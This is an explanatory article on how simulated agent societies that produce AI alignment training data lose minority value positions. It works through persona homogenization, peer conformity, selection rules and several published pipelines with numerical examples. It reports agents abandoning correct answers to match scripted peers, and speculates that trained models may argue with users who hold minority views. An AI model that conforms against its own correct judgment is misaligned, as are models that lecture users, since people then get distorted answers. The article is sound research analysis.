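# Keeping minority values alive in simulated societies that produce AI training data

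## How a simulated society becomes training data, and where minority values are lost

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text, then train them again so that their answers fit what people want and value. This second stage, called alignment, has mostly depended on paid annotators, who write good answers or mark the better of two. That is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) surveys these substitutes and sorts them into four groups by where the training signal comes from. In one group, the signal comes from an environment, and the survey lists social interaction as one such environment.

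A simulated society consists of language-model agents, each with an assigned role, that discuss, rate or react to one another's answers. For example, *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on the answers, ratings and revisions that such agents produced.

Simulated people tend to disagree about values less than real people do. A value position is an identifiable answer to a contested question of value, and it is a minority position if only a small share of the population the society represents holds it. Homogenization is the shrinking of differences in value between agents, or between one model's outputs. If a society homogenizes before its record is used for training, the minority position is missing from the data, so the next model can't learn it from them. The five available remedies are prompting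 the agents differently, building them on (or training them into) different models, mixing in human-written data, rewarding diversity during training, and keeping human judges outside the loop. Which of these can help depends on the stage at which the position disappears.

### From persona to training set

The full procedure has six steps.

1. Assign personas. For each agent the developers write a description of a person, the persona, and put it in the prompt. The words themselves come from a backbone model, the language model running underneath, and often a single backbone runs every agent.
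2. Pose questions. A contested one might be whether grown children must take a frail parent into their home.
3. Let the agents answer and rate. Each agent answers in its role, reads what others wrote, scores it, and perhaps revises its own answer.
4. Select. Some rule turns the ratings into a training set, for instance by keeping the best-rated answer to each question and discarding the rest.
5. Train. A model learns to produce the selected answers.
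6. Repeat, with the newly trained model as the backbone of the next society.

An agent "holds" a position here only in the sense that its text expresses it.

Two kinds of repetition in this list are easy to confuse. A round is one cycle of interaction among the agents (step 3), and it changes no model's weights. Whatever an agent has picked up from its neighbours is in its prompt or stored memory, so restarting the society with fresh personas erases it. A generation is one cycle of producing data and training on it (all the steps up to 5), and it does change the weights. If the model loses a position in training, restarting the society won't bring it back, so the position has to be reintroduced from human-written text or an older copy of the model.

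Stability over many rounds does not show that a simulated society would remain stable over many generations, and most studies look at only one of the two. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, followed agents through five rounds and trained no models. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analysed endless generations without any interaction between agents. Liu and colleagues ran many rounds and then trained a separate model on the result.

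### One model behind every agent

The first loss of minority values happens before the agents read each other's answers. If the same underlying model writes every answer, giving it different personas may change the phrasing but leave the opinions much the same. Some pipelines use a single model by design. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-Based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, 2024), one model plays every role in a scene and is then fine-tuned on the result.

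In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested how much simulated people can differ when they share one backbone model. They used five pairs of open models, each with 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair had been aligned to human or AI preferences. The other had not, and in most pairs it was an instruction-tuned model, trained only to follow instructions. They built populations from each model either by raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, or by putting text before the question. This text was either a persona giving race, gender, home town, age and occupation or, as a control, an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, intact or with its words scrambled.

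Murthy and colleagues' measure assumes that if a population really contains different people, one person's two answers should lie closer together than the answers of two people. In the first task, 150 simulated subjects named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. The researchers computed the perceptual distance between a subject's own two colours (internal variation) and the average distance between the colours of different subjects (population variation). The score is the difference between the two, divided by √2. If one subject's answers typically differ by 20 units and two subjects' answers by 40, the score is 20/√2, or about 14. If both figures are 40, the score is zero, however varied the answers, because every simulated subject is then drawing from the same distribution. Human participants scored 15.82.

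The second task was to judge which of two animals, or of two American politicians, is more like a third (is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?). A clustering model then estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of a given animal or politician. Among humans, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

No model reached the human score on colours. On similarity, a few non-aligned models reached the human level, but most models fell well short, and the clustering model usually gave a very low probability to there being multiple concepts. Murthy and colleagues write in their abstract that no model reaches human-like diversity, which slightly overstates their results, given the exceptions on similarity. The models also failed to reproduce the human pattern of disagreeing more about politicians than about animals.

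Aligned models were generally less diverse than their non-aligned counterparts, though the Gemma models were an exception in some settings. The regression coefficient for alignment was −0.495 in the colour task and −0.079 in the similarity task (p < 0.001 for both). Only three of the five model pairs were complete in the colour task, and four in the similarity task. Murthy and colleagues dropped the non-aligned Llama and Tulu models from the colour task because they gave too many invalid answers. Alignment cannot fully explain the lack of diversity, because internal and population variation were nearly equal in every plotted colour setting, for both aligned and non-aligned models.

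The findings on prompts matter more for anyone designing a simulated society. Prompts raised the diversity of answers more than temperature did, but prompts made of unrelated or scrambled sentences raised it more than personas did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that giving a model a persona also gives it that person's outlook.

The experiment covers step 1 and part of step 3. The agents never met, no model was trained on their answers, and the topics were colours and finches rather than values. The models are also small and now old. Xu and colleagues ran a newer test using a values survey and 18 backbones released up to April 2026. On their 0-to-100 diversity scale, five agents with different national identities and one shared backbone scored at most 36.12, compared with 44.07 for the human reference.

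### Agents give in to one another

Once the agents start reading each other's answers, some of them change their own. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) measured how often this happened after an agent had correctly answered a factual question on its own. Three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, and the agent then answered again. The share that adopted the peers' answer was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

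Those rates depend heavily on the setup. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's own first answer from it, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. A pipeline that does not show agents what they said earlier may therefore increase conformity without its designers realizing it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports that instructions also systematically shift how often agents keep a dissenting opinion to themselves.

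Ni and Zou also decoded the internal activations of agents that had given in. With the earlier answer hidden, all four models still represented the unstated fact behind their original answer (for example, the country, when the question asked for the capital of the country where a landmark stands). The agents had changed their statements, but part of what supported the old ones remained. This does little to help training, because the record contains only the statements.

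These were factual questions, and the percentages may not carry over to questions about values. The way of judging conformity certainly does not. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) calls an agent's switch to the majority's answer informational if that answer was better than the agent's own, and harmful if it was worse. A question like whether to take in a frail parent has no answer key, so switches can't be sorted this way. And even if the majority argued well, the agent's job was to represent people whom nobody has persuaded, so every switch makes it represent them less well.

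Xu and colleagues provide a first estimate of how much value diversity simulated societies lose. After one round in which agents saw each other's survey answers, diversity fell in all the systems they tested, by 1.27 points on average, and over five rounds no system returned to its starting level. That drop is small compared with the eight points that already separated the best single-backbone society from the human reference, so in this setup, at least, most of the missing diversity was missing before the agents interacted. An agent can fail at instantiation, which is expressing its assigned values at the start, or at retention, which is still expressing them after repeated interaction. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), which follows value profiles through agents' social interaction, identifies instantiation as the problem in its title.

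### Selection by majority approval

Even if personas work perfectly and nobody conforms, the minority can vanish at step 4. An invented example shows how quickly this can happen.

Of 100 agents, 90 hold position A (children must take the parent in) and 10 hold position B (they need not). Every agent rates answers that express its own position 6 and answers that express the other position 4. An A answer averages 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8, and a B answer averages 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2. The developers draw answers in random pairs, keep the better-rated answer from each pair, and train until the next society reproduces the resulting shares. A pair yields a B answer only if both its answers are B. If B's share is p, that happens with probability p², so B's share falls from 10% to 1% in one generation and to 0.01% in two.

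Nobody in this society is hostile to B. The result would be the same if the ratings were 6 and 5.9, because the rule depends only on which answer scored higher, and the larger group decides that.

A softer rule slows the decline without stopping it. Falahati and colleagues model selection with the Bradley–Terry rule, a standard model of choice, under which each of K candidates wins with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. With pairs (K = 2) and the average rating as the reward, a B answer beats an A answer about 17% of the time at first, and B's share runs 10%, 4.0%, 1.2%, 0.3%. With very many candidates their update takes a compact form:

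p_next(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the current model's outputs)

With each generation, every answer with above-average reward becomes more common at the expense of those below average. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models trained only on selected synthetic data, where any item with even a slight advantage eventually dominates.

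Falahati and colleagues' main result is more hopeful. Instead of averaging everyone's ratings, they let one group's preferences decide a fraction q of the selections and the other group's preferences decide the rest. They prove that, under certain conditions, the model then settles on a mixture that keeps both positions, with shares close to q and 1 − q. The theorem assumes idealized training that reproduces the selected data exactly, and its conditions are demanding for a small minority. Two of them are restrictive in the invented society when B's holders decide 10% of the selections.

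The number of candidates per selection affects whether a minority position survives. Suppose group B makes a fraction q of the selections, its position has a share p of the candidates, and each selection is made from K candidates. If each group always picks its own position when it is available, the next share of B's position is q[1 − (1 − p)^K] + (1 − q)p^K, which for small p is roughly qK times p. B's position can therefore recover from rarity only if qK is greater than 1. When q is 10%, selecting from pairs gives a qK of 0.2, and B's position falls from 10% to 2.8% and then 0.6%. With 20 candidates per selection, qK is 2 and the share levels off at about 8%.

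The other is strength of preference, because a small minority with mild preferences loses its place even under a rule designed to protect it. Groups that quite like each other's answers will sometimes pick them, which Falahati and colleagues call leakage. Suppose there are unlimited candidates, selection follows the Bradley–Terry rule, and the rewards are each group's ratings, 6 for its own answers and 4 for the other's. B's share still falls from 10% to 5.8% and then 3.9%. To avoid this decline, a group that rates its own answers g points above the other's must decide more than 1/(1 + e^g) of the selections, which is about 12% for a gap of two points and about 5% for three.

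The theorem assumes that q is fixed. But if a society's retrained agents do the rating, B's holders become rarer with each generation and have less say in the selection, so someone outside the loop has to keep q fixed.

### Rare positions and small samples

Once selection has made a position rare, chance alone can eliminate it. If 1% of a model's answers express a position, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that 100 independent answers will include none that express it. A 95% chance of including at least one requires 299 answers. At 0.01%, which was B's share after two generations of the pairwise rule, the chance that 100 answers will include none is 99%.

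The risk depends on the number of answers per question. A training set of 100,000 examples may contain 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions, and each question then separately carries the 37% risk that the position is absent. If it is absent, a model that reproduces the shares in its training data gives the position a share of zero, and every later generation samples from that model. This can happen without any preference against the position. Real models do not copy their training shares exactly, and an old position may survive in them at a low level, but nothing in the loop increases its share again.

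### What a measure has to capture

Whether a remedy counts as working depends on the measure used. Xu and colleagues average the distance between agents' survey answers. Another option is the entropy of positions, which measures how hard it is to guess the position of a randomly drawn agent (the sum of −p log₂ p over the positions, in bits, where p is the share of agents holding each position). A third is to name a minority position in advance and check whether any agent still holds it.

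These can differ widely. In another invented society of 100 agents, each has a position on a scale from 0 (children owe a frail parent nothing) to 10 (they must take the parent in). A minority at 5 thinks that children owe money but not a home.

| Society | Average distance | Entropy (bits) | Share at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 agents at 0, 45 at 10, 10 at 5 | 5.00 | 1.37 | 10% |
| 50 agents at 0, 50 at 10 | 5.05 | 1.00 | 0% |
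| 45 agents at 0, 45 at 10, 10 at 6 | 5.00 | 1.37 | 0% |

When the minority splits between the two camps, the average distance rises slightly. Entropy reflects the loss of the minority position in that case, but not in the last row, where the ten agents have moved to a position that nobody in the human population holds. Only the number of agents holding the named position falls to zero in both cases.

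Counting the agents that hold a minority position can also mislead, because some answers are just noise. The preprint of Murthy and colleagues' *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) reports that two random human subjects gave the same similarity judgement about half the time, and that simulated subjects agreed as often or less. By that measure, the simulated populations were at least as varied as people. But the clustering model found hardly any distinct concepts among them, so the variation was mostly noise. An agent that answers at random will sometimes give the minority position, and a single count would include it as an agent that holds that position. A safer test is to ask each agent the question several times, in different words, and count the position as alive only if the same agents keep giving it.

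## Two pipelines that train on simulated social feedback

Stable Alignment (Liu et al., 2024) runs steps 2 to 5 of the procedure above once. In MATRIX (Pang, 2024), one model plays every role. Both methods aimed to reduce the need for human annotation, not to preserve disagreement, but their published details are enough to trace what would happen to a minority answer in each.

### A hundred agents without personas

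Liu and colleagues built three societies, each with 100 agents on a 10×10 grid. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 wrote every agent's words in the first society, text-davinci-003 in the second and GPT-4 in the third. The researchers asked the agents 9,662 questions from a dataset that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had released for alignment training. They call these questions controversial, but most of the examples they print are requests for help with crimes that people hardly disagree about, such as stealing from a cash register without getting caught.

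For each question, one agent searches its memory for similar questions. If it finds a close enough match, its old answer goes into the prompt. The agent then drafts an answer, and some of the other agents rate the draft from 1 to 7 and explain their ratings. The first agent revises its answer using these comments and stores the revision. Separate observer agents, which run on GPT-3.5 and have no memory, rate both the draft and the revision for alignment and for engagement (how much one would like to keep talking to the writer). The simulation stops when the product of the two average ratings no longer rises.

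Step 1 is almost entirely missing. The prompt for a draft contains the agent's number, from 1 to 100, and its past answers to similar questions, but no description of a person. Agents in the same society could therefore differ only through random sampling and their accumulated memories.

Even if an agent starts out with a minority position, the rating question works against that position. Liu and colleagues asked the agents how far an answer was "aligned with shared social values", not whether they agreed with it. An agent that thinks grown children need not take in a frail parent could correctly judge that most people disagree, and so give its own position a low rating. In the invented society of 90 and 10 agents, the ten who held position B rated it highly, but they might not if they were asked this question.

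Memory can make such a loss last for the rest of the simulation. The agent stores the answer it gave after hearing from the others, and that answer constrains its later replies to similar questions. Liu and colleagues write that each stored answer reflects "a group consensus rather than an individual opinion". Storing the agent's first draft as well would be easy and might help, since Ni and Zou found that agents give in less when they can see what they first said.

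### How a low rating becomes a penalty

The simulations produced 169,000 training samples, and the training had three stages:

1. Imitation. The model trains on several answers to the same question, together with their ratings.
2. Self-critic. It learns to write the feedback that explains why an answer is good or bad.
3. Realignment. It receives a question with a badly rated answer attached, and learns to write both the feedback and a better answer.

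Imitation and realignment use a loss that Liu and colleagues call contrastive preference optimization. Let J be the ordinary training loss on an answer, a number that is high when the model finds the answer improbable. Ordinary fine-tuning picks one answer and lowers its J. The contrastive loss adds a penalty for the other answers in the same mini-batch:

J_total = J_best + λ · Σ max{J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i) · M, 0}

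Here r is an answer's rating, "best" marks the answer with the highest rating, and the sum runs over the rest. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and used mini-batches of four, so each had one best answer and three worse ones. M is a constant whose value they do not report.

Take the question about the frail parent, with M at 0.5 and invented values for the ratings and losses.

| Answer | Rating | J | Penalty before weighting |
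|---|---|---|---|
| Take the parent in | 6 | 1.0 | none (best answer) |
| Take the parent in and pay for help | 5 | 1.2 | 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Take turns with brothers and sisters | 5 | 1.9 | 1.0 − 1.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, so 0 |
| Children need not take the parent in | 3 | 1.4 | 1.0 − 1.4 + 1.5 = 1.1 |

The penalties add up to 1.4, so the total loss is 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.28. Most of the penalty comes from the minority answer. Its J has a minus sign in the formula, so training can reduce the total loss by making the answer less probable, which raises its J. This continues until its J is 1.5 above that of the best answer. If J is averaged over tokens (words or pieces of words), as it usually is, the probability of a typical token in the minority answer falls from about 67% to about 22% of that of a typical token in the best answer.

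The size of the rating gap determines how far the push goes before it stops. It does not affect the strength of the push, because each active penalty has the same weight of 0.2. The answer about paying for help only has to fall 0.5 behind the best one before the push stops.

So training lowers the probability of a minority answer that gets a low rating, which is worse than leaving the answer out. Training on the best answer alone would have changed that probability only as a side effect. This is an inference from the formula, since Liu and colleagues report no test on questions where people's values differ. The later stages would probably make things worse, because they teach the model to explain what is wrong with low-rated answers and to correct them when they appear in a prompt. The model may well then argue with a user who holds the minority view and only wanted help acting on it.

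The problem arises partly because the rating is a single number. An answer that would help somebody rob a bank and an answer that few people agree with can both get a 3, and the loss treats them alike. The method is meant to make the model unlearn answers like the first. To keep the model from also unlearning the second, developers would need a separate label for "unpopular but acceptable", which the simulation doesn't produce.

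Liu and colleagues' pseudo-code differs slightly from their formula. It averages the three penalties before replacing a negative result with zero. In the example, the average is 0.33 and the total loss is about 1.07. This pushes the minority answer in the same direction but a third as strongly, and the push could end early if the other two answers have fallen far enough behind. The penalty has to stay modest in either version, because alignment ratings fell and the model's text became less fluent when the researchers raised λ or added more low-rated answers.

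### What the evaluations could detect

Liu and colleagues applied their training to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that already followed instructions. Human raters gave the trained model's answers to a set of test questions 7.35 out of 10 for alignment, compared with 6.54 for the best of seven baselines and 7.72 for ChatGPT. When the researchers appended a bad answer to each question to mislead the model, it scored 8.23 and the best baseline scored 6.24. In direct comparisons, raters found it at least as good as ChatGPT 66% of the time on the ordinary questions and 69% of the time on the adversarial ones.

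Because these raters were people and their ratings were not used in training, the ratings are better evidence than another model's opinion. But the raters used the same criteria as the agents (harmlessness, lack of bias, honesty and helpfulness), so a model that had lost every minority position could score as well as one that had kept them.

Interaction between agents made fairly little difference on the ordinary questions. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on data from a simulation with a single agent, it scored 7.22 instead of 7.35. The difference was larger on a test with toxic prompts, where the score fell from 13.7 to 11.5. They attribute the drop to the lone agent's lack of opportunity to improve during the simulation, and do not cite variety of opinion as a factor.

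Liu and colleagues analyze data diversity in Appendix A.2 with a circular chart that shows the main verbs of the instructions in the inner ring and their direct objects in the outer ring. "Remove fingerprints" and "rob a bank" would count as two different combinations. They conclude from the chart that their data are more diverse than Alpaca's instruction data and than Anthropic's pairs of better and worse answers, but they give no numerical score. The same appendix lists about 42,000 samples in the first release of the data and 93,800 in the second, both well below the 169,000 in the main text.

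A chart of this kind can't show a loss of values. "Should I take in my father?" has the same verb and object whether all the answers are yes or a tenth are no. The instructions also come largely from the question set and the templates for the three training stages, so their variety reveals little about the agents.

Liu and colleagues kept LLaMA, the model they meant to train, out of the simulation to avoid model collapse, the deterioration of models that train on generated text. This precaution prevents the model from training on its own output, but it does not widen the range of values in the society, because the OpenAI models still wrote everything. A developer could extend the precaution by running every later society on the same outside model. Losses would then not compound from one generation to the next, but each new model would inherit the outside model's range of opinion.

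Liu and colleagues concede in their ethics statement that simulations with publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream judgments. They suggest that representing some under-represented groups accurately may require models trained on data from those communities. That could solve the problem of instantiation, but it would leave the selection step unchanged. If ten of a hundred agents ran on a community's model, they would write the minority answer, the other ninety would rate it low, and the loss would push the trained model away from it.

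### One model plays every role

Pang's MATRIX starts from a user's request and the model's first answer to it. The same model then generates a set of roles, at most four in the experiments, and simulates what would happen if the user followed the answer. For a request about stealing money from a bank, the roles are a robber who studies the security system, a bank employee who tries to talk him out of the robbery, and a policeman who investigates.

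The same model also acts as a "social modulator", which checks whether each action is plausible, decides which characters learn of it, and writes a short critique of any harm the action might do. After at most 12 interactions, the modulator summarizes the consequences. The model reads the summary, criticizes its first answer and writes a new one. Pang ran this process on 6,000 helpful and 6,000 harmful requests, then fine-tuned the model on the revised answers and on dialogues from the simulations so that it could later answer without running a simulation.

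The best-known result is that a tuned model with 13 billion parameters did better than GPT-4 in 875 human ratings. Thirty-five volunteers each judged 25 questions from a sample of 100 harmful requests in a safety dataset. They first read a scoring guide and OpenAI's usage policy. For each question, they then saw two anonymous answers and chose the better one or declared a tie.

The ratings therefore measured how well a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it can express more than one view on a contested question. Pang prints sample answers from the larger, 30-billion-parameter model, including one to a question about burning a car to destroy evidence. GPT-4 refuses in a single sentence, while the MATRIX-tuned model explains the legal and environmental consequences and recommends a lawyer. Volunteers might understandably prefer the second kind of refusal.

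Pang also reports a large win over Stable Alignment, with 80% wins and 4% losses on one dataset as judged by GPT-4. But Liu and colleagues' training code was not available, so the comparison used a substitute that trained only on the highest-rated answers. The result therefore doesn't show how well the contrastive loss works.

### Stakeholders and value positions

MATRIX has more varied characters than Stable Alignment. Its simulations with more agents led to more harmless answers, which Pang credits to a "wider array of viewpoints." It's doubtful that these viewpoints reflect different values. In the prompt that creates the cast, Pang asks for front-line workers, managers, government staff and ordinary civilians, each with a name, an age, traits and a status. These people have different things to gain and lose, but they need not disagree about what is right.

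For the frail parent, such a cast might include the daughter, the father, the manager of a care home and a social worker. The daughter would lose her evenings if she took her father in, and the manager would gain a customer if he moved into the home, yet all four might believe that a good daughter takes her father in. Two daughters in the same situation, on the other hand, may disagree completely about what they owe.

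Interests are still worth simulating. A model that has acted out the father's distress at leaving his house may mention it in its answer, and some minority positions consist mainly of concern for someone most people overlook. MATRIX could reveal such considerations, but its weakness is in how it uses them. The modulator writes the critiques, and its prompt tells it to judge whether an event would harm the user or "conflict with societal values", which implies that society has a single set of values. MATRIX then uses the summary to produce one revised answer. If the social worker had objected on principle, her objection could survive as a clause in that answer, but the training data would contain no separate answer that takes her side.

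Pang's theoretical argument has the same limitation. It compares methods by the probability that their output falls within a single set of harmless and helpful answers. By that standard, a model that always gives the same acceptable answer does as well as one that varies among all the acceptable answers.

The test that comes closest to addressing minorities measures stereotyping. After tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the unbiased answer to ambiguous questions more often, with accuracy rising from 0.44 to 0.50 for race and from 0.34 to 0.48 for age. The test doesn't show whether the model can describe what people in those groups believe.

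### No minority count and no second generation

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Pang tracked a minority position through their pipelines. Stable Alignment's records would have made this fairly easy, because they hold every draft and every revision with its ratings. One could count how many drafts express the position, how many revisions still do, how often a response expressing it has the best rating in its mini-batch, and how often the trained model expresses it. Comparing these counts would show whether the position was lost in instantiation, interaction, selection or training.

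Neither pipeline trained a second generation of models. Pang did let tuned models run the simulation again before they answered, but didn't train them on the result. The model tuned on the full mixture of data beat the untuned model's answers 93.3% of the time when it answered directly and 95.6% when it simulated first. Pang takes this as a sign that the method can keep improving a model.

In the same experiment, however, a model tuned only on harmless answers won 89.3% of the time when it answered directly but just 21.4% when it simulated first. Adding helpful answers to the training data raised the second figure to 63.3%, and only adding simulation dialogues fully restored it. Training a model on a society's approved answers can therefore damage its ability to simulate the next society. Pang measured this ability by the quality of the final answers. The characters may also have become more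 alike, since a model trained only on careful answers might well play everyone as careful, but this is a guess.

### Later pipelines

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) cite a growing body of work on optimizing language models with simulated users. Two later pipelines of this kind treat disagreement very differently.

The team behind MATRIX reused the name for a much larger simulator. In *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation*, Tang, Pang and colleagues (2024) created 1,000 agents from the anonymized profiles and posts of real X users. They sorted the agents by similarity into 200 groups, and most communication took place within a group. This might protect minorities, since agents with a rare outlook could end up together instead of each facing the majority alone. But the sorting used the text of the profiles, so it would group agents who share a value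 only if that value shows in their profiles. Tang and colleagues found that grouping gave better training data than random contact or no contact, but they did not examine whether the agents' opinions stayed different.

Minority values among the simulated agents would have made little difference to the trained model. The agents' lives and actions provided material for realistic requests, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which also ran the simulation, wrote the responses for general training. A farmer and a professor might ask different things, but the same model, with the same values, answered both. A base model trained on 20,000 examples beat Meta's instruction-tuned version, which had trained on more than 10 million, on two tests of general helpfulness. Tang and colleagues report results on capability and safety but no measure of values, and they ran one generation.

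Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) come closer to real value conflict in *Learning to Negotiate*. They gave two copies of Qwen3-14B opposing personas from a library of 25 pairs, for example one who follows protocol strictly and one who prefers to improvise. The copies negotiated over a dilemma for up to seven turns. If a judge model found that they had agreed on a plan, a final answer summarizing the plan received a score from 0 to 5 for how far it expanded people's capacity to act well, individually and together. Otherwise the reward was zero.

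Each side has one of the two seats, so a position that a tenth of the population holds gets as much of a hearing as its opposite. But the reward penalizes holding out. The model conducts eight dialogues for every dilemma, and training weights each one by subtracting the average reward of the eight from its own reward and dividing the result by their standard deviation. Suppose that seven dialogues reach agreement and score 4, and the eighth fails and scores 0. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation about 1.3, so each successful dialogue gets a weight of +0.38 and the failed one −2.65. Training therefore makes the words of the failed dialogue less probable, with seven times the weight it gives to any one agreement. The penalty is the same whether the two sides failed because they were clumsy or because the conflict had no acceptable compromise.

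This pipeline also repeats its loop more often than the others. The current model produces each batch of dialogues with a frozen copy of itself as the partner, so the 1,900 training steps amount to a long series of very short generations. During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns before agreement fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, so nothing in the objective kept the personas close to their earlier behaviour.

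Agreement may have risen because the model got better at finding plans that both sides can accept, or because its personas give up sooner. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and they did not measure how well the final plans satisfied each side. A simple check would be to show people final answers from early and late in training, together with one persona at a time, and ask whether that persona would accept the plan. If acceptance fell for either side while the agreement rate rose, the model would be learning to give in.

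## Five-culture societies: agents prompted with different values

The easiest way to put different values into a simulated society is to write them into the prompts. Survey experiments that Xu and colleagues published in June 2026 show how well this works. The researchers compared agents of different nationalities with real countries, ran the agents on different backbone models, and let them see one another's answers. These experiments cover steps 1 to 3 of the procedure, so they don't test what happens across generations.

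### The survey and the two diversity scores

The World Values Survey is an international questionnaire about religion, politics, trust, ethics and the economy. Xu and colleagues used answers from 57 countries, given between 2017 and 2020. They kept 223 of the 260 items, dropping those about details of daily life, and chose 19 of the countries. They ran the agents on 18 language models from six families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Llama). In the main setting, a society has five agents, one each from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand.

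Each persona prompt only names a country and tells the agent to answer from the "typical cultural values" of its culture. The agent then answers each item with a number, without seeing the other agents' answers.

To get the distance between two agents, Xu and colleagues square the difference between their answers to each item, add up the squares, take the square root and divide by the largest value it could have:

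distance = 100 × √(Σ (difference on the item)²) / √(Σ (number of options − 1)²)

Pairwise diversity is the average distance over all pairs of agents. For example, three invented agents might answer two items, one about trusting foreigners (from 1 to 4) and one about taking in a frail parent (from 1 to 5). The largest possible Euclidean distance between two agents' answers is then √(3² + 4²) = 5.

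| Pair | Their answers | Differences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Bo | (1, 1) and (1, 5) | 0 and 4 | 100 × 4/5 = 80 |
| Ana and Chidi | (1, 1) and (4, 1) | 3 and 0 | 100 × 3/5 = 60 |
| Bo and Chidi | (1, 5) and (4, 1) | 3 and 4 | 100 × 5/5 = 100 |

The pairwise diversity of this society is 80.

Xu and colleagues also report a spanning-tree score. They connect all the agents with as few links as possible, choosing the links with the smallest total length, and average the lengths. Here the links are Ana–Chidi and Ana–Bo, so the score is 70. Duplicates raise this score less than they raise pairwise diversity. A society of four agents like Ana and one like Bo has a pairwise diversity of 32, because Bo's disagreement appears in four of the ten pairs. Its spanning-tree score is only 20, because that disagreement appears in one of the four links.

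Squaring gives items with many options far more weight. Moving from one end of a ten-point item to the other adds 81 to the sum, compared with 9 for a four-point item and 1 for a yes-or-no item. A society could therefore lose all its minority answers to yes-or-no questions with hardly any change in its score. The square root also makes the scores less intuitive. If all the items had equally long scales, two agents who gave opposite answers to a quarter of them and identical answers to the rest would score 50.

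### Prompting alone

Xu and colleagues calculated the human reference score of 44.07 by replacing each agent's answers with the majority answers from its country. Among single-backbone societies, the one running on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 36.12 and the one running on Qwen2.5-32B scored lowest at 20.44. Measured in squared differences, the best society has only about two thirds of the human disagreement. The gap is wider on the spanning-tree score (29.60 against 39.37), which suggests that some of the simulated nationalities are near-duplicates.

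Waiting for better models may not help. In five of the six families, the newest model that Xu and colleagues tested did not produce the most diverse society.

| Family | Newest model tested | Pairwise diversity | Most diverse model | Pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.4 | 25.06 | GPT-5 mini | 31.43 |
| Claude | Opus 4.7 | 28.44 | Haiku 3.5 | 28.85 |
| Gemini | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32.55 | 2.5 Pro | 36.12 |
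| Grok | 4.3 | 27.42 | 4 | 30.60 |
| Qwen | 3.5-27B | 29.82 | 3.5-27B | 29.82 |
| Llama | 4 Scout | 23.60 | 3.1-70B | 34.98 |

The models within a family also differ in size and purpose, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of age.

Some of the measured diversity is noise. Xu and colleagues ran societies in which all five agents had the same nationality, Chinese, so that any difference between them came from random sampling. Across nine backbones, these societies still had a pairwise diversity of between 4.57 and 15.21. (The main text of the paper puts the lower end at 6.98, but that is a spanning-tree score.)

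Subtracting these figures from the main results would overcorrect. If the random differences are independent of the cultural ones, their squares add. Removing even 15.21 points of noise from 36.12 would leave √(36.12² − 15.21²), or about 33, and a society at 25 would fall to about 20. The human reference contains no sampling noise of this kind, so the real gap is somewhat wider than the raw scores suggest.

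Giving small models more than a nationality to go on did not make their answers as varied as people's. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) used personas that gave region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status as well as country. It matched these personas to 80 real respondents from each of 14 countries and always took the model's most probable answer, which removes sampling noise. On the paper's own diversity scale, which is not comparable with that of Xu and colleagues, the human respondents scored 37.9, while six untuned models with 4 to 9 billion parameters scored between 17.52 and 31.18. People used 3.61 different options per question, and the models used between 2.06 and 2.66.

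Agents can give diverse answers without representing their countries, so Xu and colleagues also measured alignment, meaning how close each agent's answers are to the majority answers of its own country. Diversity did not clearly rise with alignment across the 18 single-backbone societies, although a society with perfect alignment would have a diversity of exactly 44.07. The correlation was −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

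Grok 3's agents gave answers comparatively close to those of their countries, but they differed little from one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents were the most diverse but matched their countries less well. Some of the disagreement behind the study's highest diversity score therefore doesn't exist among the real countries, and a developer who chose a backbone model by that score alone would be training on some of that artificial disagreement.

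Zhang and colleagues found a much stronger correlation between alignment and diversity, −0.91, among their six untuned models. This may be because they used a different measure of alignment, comparing each agent with an individual respondent. A short description predicts an individual's answers poorly, and a model that can't predict a person's answers can raise its alignment by giving common or middling ones, which lowers its diversity.

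### More countries, more agents, more models

Choosing different countries barely helped. Xu and colleagues used three recent backbones to score the diversity of all 11,628 possible sets of five countries from a pool of 19. The most diverse set scored between 29.2 and 35.5, depending on the backbone, and most sets scored between 20 and 30.

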